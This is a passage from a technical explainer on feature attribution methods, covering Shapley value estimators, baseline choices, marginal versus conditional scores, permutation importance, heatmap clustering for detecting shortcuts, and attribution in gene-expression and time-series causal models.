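π(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988. The weight does not measure closeness to the original input. With four features, it is ¼ for a set of one or three features and ⅛ for a set of two, so an almost empty input counts as much as an almost complete one. For the empty and full sets the formula divides by zero, and KernelSHAP instead forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both, which guarantees completeness.

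For the review filter, the surrogate must return 0 for the empty review and 1 for the full one, so the two scores sum to 1. The filter outputs 1 for either word alone, so scores of 0.5 each give the smallest squared error. With more features, the analyst runs the model on a random sample of the feature sets and solves the same regression. Every run helps to estimate all n scores. Chen and colleagues found that, on datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each set with its complement (all the other features) converged faster than any other method they tried.

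### Why trees allow an exact answer

Some kinds of model don't require sampling. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values quickly and exactly for decision trees, but it needs access to the trees themselves, so someone who can only send queries can't use it.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and returns the number stored at the leaf the input reaches. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. TreeSHAP works down the tree and tracks what share of the feature sets of each size would reach each branch, so it doesn't have to run the model on each set separately. Because the scores are linear, the scores for an ensemble are the sums of the scores for its trees.

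For T trees with up to L leaves, depth D and M features, this cuts the number of steps from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² to D. Ordinary deep networks have no equivalent method. Chen and colleagues list fast methods for them, such as DeepSHAP, but classify these as biased, meaning that their answers contain an error that more computation doesn't remove.

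### What one score per feature hides

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, every feature equals 1, and the baseline is zero. The output is 3. The product contributes 2 only when x₂ and x₃ are both present, so each gets half, and all three Shapley values are 1. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has the same output and scores at this point, but setting x₂ to zero lowers its output by 1, compared with 2 for the first model. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the first function to argue that equal scores are misleading here, and proposes finding groups of interacting features and giving each group a single score.

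Interaction scores keep the features separate and add a number for each pair. For features i and j, the starting point is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which measures how far the effect of adding both features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley interaction index averages it over the sets S of other features, with weights like those in the Shapley formula. For x₂ and x₃ it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, whether or not x₁ is present. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, give half of this to each feature and subtract it from that feature's Shapley value to leave a "main effect". The main effects are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ and x₃, with an interaction of 2 between the last two. This describes the model exactly.

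The interaction for the review filter has the opposite sign, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both main effects are 1 because either word is enough alone, and the −1 cancels the double counting when both words are present. The Shapley values of 0.5 did not show that the words were interchangeable.

Lundberg and colleagues also applied the method to a model of mortality, trained on 9,932 people in a US health survey with up to 20 years of follow-up. The Shapley value of the same high blood pressure varied a lot from person to person, mostly because of an interaction with age. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

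Pairwise scores can still miss how features interact. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 when at least two are present. Any pair has an interaction of +1 if the third feature is absent, because both are needed, and −1 if it is present, because either is enough. The average is zero, even though the features interact. Researchers have proposed alternatives with different axioms. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the raw Shapley interaction index and the ordinary Shapley values together do not generally sum to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines scores that do. For the majority vote, these scores are positive for every pair, so they show that the features interact but not that the interaction changes sign.

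The number of scores also grows quickly. One hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Recent methods assume that only a few combinations matter and search for those. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes its predecessor, SPEX, as the first robust method of this kind to reach about 1,000 features.

### Fewer queries, and how far off the estimates are

Interactions are also the main reason Shapley estimates need so many queries. If features never interacted, each would add the same amount in every ordering, and one ordering would be enough. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that about half of this complexity is irrelevant. For each set S with complement Sᶜ, the paper splits v(S) into an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

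In the review filter, each word alone gives an output of 1, and the two single-word sets are complements, so the odd part is 0 for both. The odd part is −½ for the empty review and ½ for the full one. These values rise linearly, by ½ per word, so the interaction is entirely in the even part. Running the model on complementary pairs of sets worked so well because it lets the regression separate the odd and even parts automatically.

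Their estimator, OddSHAP, runs the model on such pairs and fits a tree ensemble to the results to find which combinations of three, five or more features matter. It then repeats the regression with those combinations included. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators on eight prediction tasks, using about 100 queries per feature. On health-survey data with 79 features, the mean squared error was 0.0035 for sampled orderings, 0.00062 for LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP) and 0.000058 for OddSHAP. The typical error per score was therefore about 0.06 with sampled orderings and under 0.01 with OddSHAP.

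The gain was smaller on neural networks. RegressionMSR was the most accurate method for both a language model that rated film reviews and a transformer that classified images, with OddSHAP close behind. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) introduced RegressionMSR, which computes exact Shapley values for a surrogate, often a tree ensemble, and then corrects the surrogate's errors by sampling. The other six tasks used tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP can supply the correct Shapley values for them, and a tree surrogate probably suits those models especially well. Another method, which assumes that no interaction involves five or more features, did very well on most of the tree models, but its squared error on the image transformer was about 40 times OddSHAP's. Deep networks evidently do combine many features at once, so an estimator's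 accuracy on tabular data is weak evidence of its accuracy on text or images.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions on the model's output, on the order of n(log n)⁴ queries are enough for KernelSHAP's error to settle into its predictable large-sample pattern. For LeverageSHAP, on the order of n(log n)² are enough. Both grow far more slowly than 2ⁿ, but an analyst can't work out from these growth rates alone how many queries a particular model needs.

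In practice the analyst doesn't know the true values and has to estimate the error from the samples. One way is to repeat the calculation with new random draws and measure the spread of the results. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) ran the calculation 150 times for each number of orderings and found that the spread shrank as the number of orderings rose. Some software stops sampling once the estimated variance is low enough. If two features' scores differ by less than the spread, their ranking may be due to chance.

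Even when the spread is small, a model trained on a new sample could have different scores. Analysts often rank features by their average absolute SHAP values over a dataset. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) provides a method for putting confidence intervals on those averages, to account for uncertainty that comes from the data. According to the paper, no earlier method did this. The intervals become accurate as the dataset grows, and they describe the underlying relationship between the features and the outcome, not the output of one trained model.

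### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Model runs for one explanation | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Queries | One per patch or feature, plus one for the original | Change in output when only this part is covered |
| LIME | Queries | Set by the analyst; 5,000 in an early example | Weight in a linear model fitted near the input |
| Exact Shapley value | Queries | 2ⁿ | Average change when the feature arrives, over all orderings |
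| Sampled orderings | Queries | n + 1 per ordering | Estimate of the Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP and its variants | Queries | Set by the analyst; about 100 per feature in the 2026 tests | Estimate of the Shapley value |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | None; it reads the trees directly | Exact Shapley value for a given meaning of "absent" |
| Pairwise interaction score | Queries, or the trees | Up to 2ⁿ if exact | How far two features' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects |

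An analyst with access to a tree ensemble has little reason to use anything but TreeSHAP. If the model is fast and has up to about 15 features, the analyst can run it on all 2ⁿ feature subsets, 32,768 at most, and avoid sampling error. Otherwise, the evidence favours regression on complementary pairs of subsets, with a surrogate that captures interactions if the analyst can make more than about 10 queries per feature. With fewer queries, OddSHAP itself uses only its tree surrogate.

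Long texts still require many queries. At 100 queries per feature, a 1,000-token prompt would take 100,000 runs of a language model. Analysts therefore often score larger units than tokens. ContextCite, a method similar to LIME, usually scores whole sentences.

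## Why does the choice of baseline data change the answer?

Every contribution score is relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the score measures. In the film-review filter, "dreadful" and "tedious" each had a Shapley value of ½ compared with an empty review. Compared with a review that contains only "dreadful", both words score 0, because the filter flags that review too.

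The same thing happens in trained networks. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of four terms plus noise. One term was a feature x₂ with an average of 2. Integrated gradients describes the network correctly with either a baseline of zero or the average input as the baseline, but the scores for x₂ differ. They average about 2 with the zero baseline. With the average input, they centre on zero, and x₂ scores zero in a case where it equals 2.

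### Zeros, averages and masks

Sundararajan and colleagues chose black images and zero embeddings as baselines to convey a "complete absence of signal". But in integrated gradients, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for a black pixel on a black baseline, so the pixel gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal get no credit. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a more serious case, in which a black baseline gives a dark skin lesion no importance even though black is strongly associated with melanoma. A zero baseline causes the same problem in tabular data. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it contributes nothing to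 the patient's predicted risk.

Other image baselines also give too little credit to some pixels. A blurred copy of the photograph gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes them. Random noise has no fixed colour, but some pixels will match it by chance, so the analyst has to average over many noise images. Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines by removing the top-scoring pixels and measuring how much the output fell. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring, so the ranking of baselines depends partly on how the test removes pixels.

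The average of many word embeddings may be unlike anything the model saw in training, even though it seems more neutral than zero. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces a model's answers to their sources in text, images, audio and video, reports a clear failure of this kind. Replacing a random text passage with average embeddings lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, so the model gave each token of the answer, on average, less than a fifth of its earlier probability. The drop was the same whichever passage was replaced, so it measured the damage from the replacement and not the passage's contribution. With blank tokens, the drop was only 0.03 nats. On video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

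Researchers disagree about using mask tokens, which stand for hidden words, as baselines. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a model that learned to fill in masked words at every position, so the token has a learned meaning of "no information here". The paper notes that autoregressive models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it, have no trained equivalent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless picks a mask token for each language model it studies and calls this a clean baseline. The first position is more convincing, because there is no reason to expect a model to treat a token as a blank unless it was trained to.

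Unfamiliar stand-ins can also push a model towards one answer, an effect called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal method would credit those irrelevant parts with the diagnosis.

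Their remedy, MCal, adds a small linear correction to the model's outputs. They train it so that the prediction for an altered input matches the prediction for the original, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. With this correction, LIME and SHAP were better at finding features in brain scans that were enough to preserve the original prediction. But the scores are for the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use.

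A transformer can avoid a stand-in by blocking attention to the absent token, so that no other token receives information from it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) takes this approach with models that answer questions about images, on the grounds that even black pixels carry information. However, built-in support for missing features does not guarantee neutrality. XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, accepts missing values directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using this option made missingness bias worse on two medical datasets.

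### Two ways to draw from the training data

The analyst can use many real examples as baselines instead of choosing one. Expected gradients, for instance, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training set. This means a black pixel can get credit, because the same pixel is another colour in other images. The average needs more samples to converge than integrated gradients with a single baseline.

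For Shapley values, there are two ways to fill in the absent features. Let x_S be the values of the features that the analyst keeps, and X_R the values drawn for the rest. The two versions of v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S],

where E means the average over the training data. The marginal version draws the absent features without regard to the ones kept. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the ones kept. If the analyst keeps a patient's age of 80 and removes blood pressure, the marginal version may fill in the blood pressure of a 20-year-old, while the conditional version uses those of other 80-year-olds. Many papers call the two versions "interventional" and "observational". As Sarpong and Commey note, they agree only when the features are statistically independent.

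*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example of how much they can differ. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output doesn't depend on x₂. Half the training data are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). The input is (1, 1), and the output is 1.

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
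| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the analyst keeps x₂ = 1 and removes x₁. The marginal version draws x₁ from all the data, so x₁ is 0 half the time and the average output is ½. The conditional version uses only the rows with x₂ = 1, and x₁ is 1 in all of them.

In the marginal version, x₁ adds ½ whether it is added first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first adds ½ and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the output minus the average output, but the conditional version gives half of that to x₂, which the model never uses.

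### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues consider this a flaw in the conditional version. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find x₂'s effect on the output, an analyst should therefore set x₂ and leave x₁ alone. Learning that x₂ is 1 gives information about x₁, and conditional scores mix that information with the effect of x₂. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but treated features as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition.

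Supporters of conditional scores object that marginal scores ignore how real features depend on each other. Aas and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, modified KernelSHAP to account for this dependence, and in simulations their estimates were closer to the true Shapley values than the original method's were. Jullum and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values, advise against assuming independence because it often gives incorrect results. Both groups define correctness by the conditional value, so these comparisons can't settle which value an analyst should want.

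Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Their first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring. Ranking features by marginal score reduced the predicted risk much more than ranking them by conditional score. This result is almost true by definition, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The example still fits the purpose, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't help the applicant.

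Their second case is a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because a gene the lasso had dropped could still get credit. The biologist could also train an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and use marginal scores.

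The two camps also disagree about what conditional scores mean for fairness audits. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index also received a non-zero conditional score, although the model did not use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could help an auditor discover that a model depends on an excluded sensitive attribute through correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the attribute directly. Their diabetes model used three of its ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero conditional scores. A conditional score can reveal a possible proxy, but an auditor needs marginal scores, or the model's code, to find out which features the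 model uses directly.

### What each version costs

Marginal scores require running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the example, keeping x₂ = 1 and drawing x₁ = 0 produces the input (0, 1), which is not in the data. The model x₁ gives a sensible output there, but any linear model whose two weights sum to 1 would fit the data equally well. One such model, −9x₁ + 10x₂, matches x₁ on every real input but returns −9 at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 1). Its marginal scores for the input (1, 1) are −4.5 and 5, while its conditional scores are still 0.25 each. The large scores are useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model would handle strange inputs, but much less useful to someone who only wants to understand its decisions on real cases.

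Some methods draw a value for each absent feature separately, which also breaks the links among the absent features and makes impossible combinations more common. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation that people find easy to follow may still be computed from unrealistic inputs.

Conditional scores avoid these inputs but are much harder to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) explains that the analyst needs the distribution of the absent features given any possible set of kept ones. Looking up matching rows fails when the data are sparse. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the training data. Keeping any one feature then leaves only that input's own row, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score.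 Adding a tiny amount of noise to continuous data is enough to cause this. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count. Aas and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the features, such as a multivariate normal distribution, but errors in that model can carry over into the scores.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report these choices with the scores. Anyone who controls the model or the baseline sample can also distort the scores, so readers need to know where both came from.

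### How much correlation degrades the scores

Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, used simulated data with known weights to measure how correlation between features affects attribution scores. Each dataset had 20 features, with correlations either kept within ±0.3 or unrestricted. Fluri trained a small network on each dataset and calculated the fraction of the variation in the true weights that the attribution scores explained. One of the methods, DeepLIFT (from Shrikumar and colleagues), works backwards through the network and compares each neuron's activation with its value at the baseline. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

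| Method | Weak correlation | Strong correlation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.174 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.146 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.107 | 0.101 |

The first three methods lost between a quarter and a third of their already low accuracy. The networks may account for part of this drop, because the true weights describe the data and not what each network learned. A network can predict well from correlated features while weighting them quite differently from the true formula. Poorer predictions don't explain the drop, since the networks predicted new cases slightly better when correlations were strong.

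*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), which introduced a set of synthetic datasets called XAI-Bench, also found that scores generally became less faithful as features became more correlated, meaning that they were worse at predicting what the model does when features change. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used the benchmark to compare five methods and found that correlation affected the quality of the scores more than the choice of method did.

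Correlation also makes rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant would depend on the seed. Conditional scores don't solve this when the two features have equal causal effects. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%, but features with equal effects are then tied.

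## How are predictors found across a whole dataset?

A score for one prediction may describe an unusual case. To learn what a model relies on in general, an analyst has to combine results from many inputs, either by averaging attribution scores or by measuring how much the model's errors grow when the analyst removes the information in a column of data.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose feature j has the score aⱼ(x) for each of N inputs. The usual global score is the average size of those scores:

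Aⱼ = (1/N) Σ |aⱼ(x)|.

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. In a linear model with the average input as the baseline, each feature's scores sum to zero over the dataset, so a signed average would make every feature look unimportant.

An average also hides how a feature's scores vary across predictions. A feature that adds 0.1 to every prediction gets the same global score as one that adds 10 to one prediction in a hundred, though the second may be a rare diagnosis that decides the outcome for a few patients. A feature can also rank highly without improving accuracy, as happened with the decision trees trained on random data.

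Averaging heatmaps across images can also hide what a network uses, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a network that recognises ships. Its heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse on some ships and the sails or bow on others, but the average heatmap highlights only the centre of the image.

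One solution is to average by object instead of by pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a network learning to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break down a wall. They divided the average relevance of each object's pixels by the average for the whole frame, and repeated this at different stages of training. The ball was relevant early on. The paddle gained relevance next, followed by the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall.

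### Shuffling a column or retraining without it

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a column. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles column j so that each row gets a value from some other row, and measures the error again:

PIⱼ = error with column j shuffled − error with the original data.

According to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Permutation Feature Importance*, the method goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended it to any model in 2018. It requires only the correct answers and the ability to query the model. A single shuffle can give a misleading result, so analysts usually repeat it and average the results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that shuffling can also create unrealistic rows when columns are correlated, a problem shared by marginal Shapley values.

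Permutation importance gives the full credit for an interaction to every feature involved. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model correctly predicts y = x₁·x₂. Shuffling either column alone makes half the predictions wrong by 2, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling both columns also raises it to 2. The two importances therefore sum to 4, twice the effect of shuffling both columns.

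The other approach is to train a new model without column j and compare its error with the original model's. This takes a full training run for every column, so it is rarely practical for large networks.

Shuffling and retraining give very different results when columns repeat the same information. Suppose a database stores one measurement twice, in columns x₁ and x₂. The measurement is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome y equals it. As before, any linear model whose two weights sum to 1 fits this data perfectly. The table compares three such models, listing the result for x₁ first and x₂ second.

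| Model | Average absolute Shapley value (marginal) | Permutation importance | Rise in error after retraining without the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| −9x₁ + 10x₂ | 9 and 10 | 162 and 200 | 0 and 0 |

Retraining without one copy gives an importance of zero every time, because the new model can get the same information from the remaining copy. Permutation importance depends on how the existing model uses the two columns. It is very large in the third model because shuffling one column creates rows in which the copies differ, and the large weights turn that difference into large errors.

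The measurement is still useful despite the zeros. If both columns are removed, the best a new model can do is always predict 0, which gives an error of 1. An analyst who knows about the duplication can also shuffle both columns in the same order, which keeps the copies equal. The error then rises to 2 for all three models. It is higher than 1 because the existing models still use the shuffled values, whereas a retrained model learns to predict without the columns.

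The right method depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to know whether a broken sensor would harm a model already in use should shuffle that sensor's column. A hospital that wants to know whether it can stop paying for a blood test should retrain the model without it. The *Permutation feature importance* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, warns that shuffling measures a feature's importance to one model, not its intrinsic predictive value. A poor model may ignore a column that a better one would use heavily.

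Real data can contain far more redundancy than two copies. Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Explainability and its Limits in Machine Learning in Gene Expression Models*, found that they could mask 2,810 features without making predictions worse, but masking the 6,697 most important features did make them worse.

### Training data and held-out data

Permutation importance can also depend on whether the analyst shuffles training data or new data. For example, a decision tree might memorise which patients died by their record numbers. Shuffling the record numbers in the training data would ruin its predictions, so the column would look very important. Record numbers don't help the tree predict outcomes for new patients, so shuffling them there would barely change the average error.

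XMLX's *Feature Importance* traces such gaps to chance patterns, found only in the training sample, that the model has overfitted. The *Model Interpretation* chapter for mlr3, a machine-learning package, therefore recommends computing permutation importance on an independent test set. It adds that the choice of dataset matters less for Shapley values, which don't measure accuracy. Comparing importance on both sets is still useful, because a column that matters on training data but not on held-out data is a sign of overfitting.

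Held-out data can't expose a shortcut, such as a watermark, that is present in the training and test examples alike.

### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Both did very well on test images of horses. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the network relied on the horse and rider. For some images, though, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source.

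About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

A person can find shortcuts by looking through heatmaps one at a time, but this is slow and rare shortcuts are easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically.

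1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps to each other and divides the resulting network where the links are weakest.
4. Look for large jumps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

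For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between the two formats. SpRAy compares where the relevance is, so it would have more trouble with a shortcut that can appear anywhere in an image.

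Clustering can reveal faults that manual inspection misses. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing a fault. Clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy then revealed an unexpected group of aeroplane images in which the network relied on the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

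### Finding cancer genes among 60,660 candidates

A person can see that a source tag has nothing to do with horses, but a bad explanation is much harder to recognise in genetics, because almost any list of active genes has some biological meaning. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) tested how much that meaning reveals about the model.

Grundy trained a network with convolution and attention layers to tell 33 types of tumour apart. The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples, and included the activity of 60,660 genes in each sample. The network classified 93.1% of test samples correctly. Grundy then used several attribution methods to rank the genes for each tumour type.

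The top genes from gradient times input looked convincing. They included KLK3, which encodes the protein that doctors measure in prostate cancer tests; ALB, the gene for albumin, which the liver makes; and well-known markers of thyroid (TG) and lung (SFTPB) tissue.

Biologists usually then test such a list with an enrichment analysis, which computes the overlap between the top-ranked genes and established gene sets for various biological processes (Bontonou, 2024). Grundy used sets of genes whose activity changes after an experimental intervention. Gradient times input produced 54 statistically significant associations, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with matching levels of activity and none for the plain gradient.

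Two control rankings also beat the random genes. One ordered the genes by their average activity, without using any model. The other applied attribution to a network that Grundy had not trained. Both gave significant associations that were specific to each tumour type and matched the right tissue. Beating random genes, the usual standard, therefore doesn't show that the network had learned real biology or that gradient times input had found it.

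The likely reason is that gradient times input multiplies a slope by the gene's activity. ALB is very active in liver samples, so it can get a high score even if the slopes are random. The ranking can therefore reflect real biology in the data that the network hasn't learned.

To test whether the rankings reflected the classifier's behaviour, Grundy replaced the values of the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. The margin here is the correct answer's lead over the other answers, in logits.

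| Source of the ranking | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attribution on an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with matching activity | Less than 1 |

The trained rankings clearly did better than the controls, so they contain information about this classifier. But the ranking from the untrained network had about 70% of the effect of gradient times input, and ranking by average activity had 60%. Without the controls, a fall of 28.6 logits would have looked like much stronger evidence for the attribution method than it is.

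The rankings were also unstable. Grundy compared sets of marker genes using the Jaccard index, the number of genes two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.23 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and 0.20 for networks with different configurations. Two lists of ten genes with an index of 0.23 would share fewer than four. Many genes carry the same information about a tissue, so equally accurate networks can rely on different ones, just as linear models can split weight differently between two copies of a column. The top genes from a single network therefore depend partly on its random seed. Caraker and colleagues' remedy for unstable SHAP rankings, averaging over many retrained models, would at least show which genes recur.

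The recovered gene sets mostly reflected the tissue a tumour came from rather than what had made it cancerous, which makes sense because a network can separate liver tumours from lung tumours by recognising liver and lung. It can therefore reach high accuracy without learning about malignancy. Grundy concludes that researchers should use controls that account for gene activity and directly test whether the model depends on the genes.

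### Reading causes from a forecasting model

ALB helps to identify a liver tumour, but that doesn't mean albumin causes it. A predictor's high rank is evidence only of association unless further assumptions rule out the other explanations.

In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) set out such assumptions for time series. Time order helps because a cause has to come before its effect. They train a transformer to predict the next value of every variable from the last L values of all of them. Then they use AttnLRP to score how much each past value contributes to each prediction, and average the absolute scores over the data. For each variable, they take the k highest-scoring past values as its direct causes.

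The justification is a theorem about the slope of a probability. Let y be the next value of the target variable, x all the recorded past values in the window, and p(y | x) the probability density of y given x. Wang and colleagues define

Hⱼ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂xⱼ)²],

which is zero only if changing xⱼ never alters the distribution of y while the other past values stay fixed. They prove that xⱼ is a direct cause of y exactly when Hⱼ is greater than zero, provided that four main assumptions hold.

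- Unrecorded variables do not create a link between the target and a past value that isn't one of its causes.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The window is long enough to include every direct cause.
- Separate causal effects do not cancel each other out exactly, an assumption known as faithfulness.

The proof has two cases. If xⱼ is not a direct cause, the true causes already contain all the information the past holds about y, so the slope is zero. If xⱼ is a direct cause, y must still depend on it when the other values are fixed, because faithfulness rules out an exact cancellation. The theorem also requires the past values to vary freely over a full range of combinations. Two copies of a column break this condition because they never take different values, so no one can tell from the data which copy is the cause.

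The assumption about unrecorded variables is the hardest to defend. Suppose a flu outbreak raises pharmacy sales after one day and hospital admissions after two. Sales then help to forecast the next day's admissions, so a transformer without data on infections would use them, even though closing the pharmacies would not reduce admissions. If the data included daily infections, sales would not improve the forecast and their true slope would be zero.

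Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known causes. It did as well as or better than established methods for finding causes in time series, including when there were many variables, long delays or nonlinear effects. In simple linear systems, some of the established methods needed less data. The transformer produced more false links as the number of hidden variables rose. Wang and colleagues reduced these by passing the transformer's links to a slower statistical method designed for hidden variables. This combination was much more accurate than the transformer alone.

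The theorem concerns the true distribution, but the practical method relies on a trained network that only approximates it, and uses AttnLRP scores in place of the slopes. Wang and colleagues also train the network on squared error, which teaches it to predict the average of y, so this version could miss a cause that changes only how variable y is, even though that cause would have a positive Hⱼ. A real network's scores are never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose k, and therefore how many causes to report. The proof isn't specific to transformers, and any model that fits the distribution well enough would work.

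Wang and colleagues rank the candidate causes separately for each sample to show which links are more reliable. In their simulations, true causes had higher average ranks, and their ranks varied less. The method measures how consistent one trained model is across samples, but a retrained model might rank the candidates differently.

### Putting error bars on the scores

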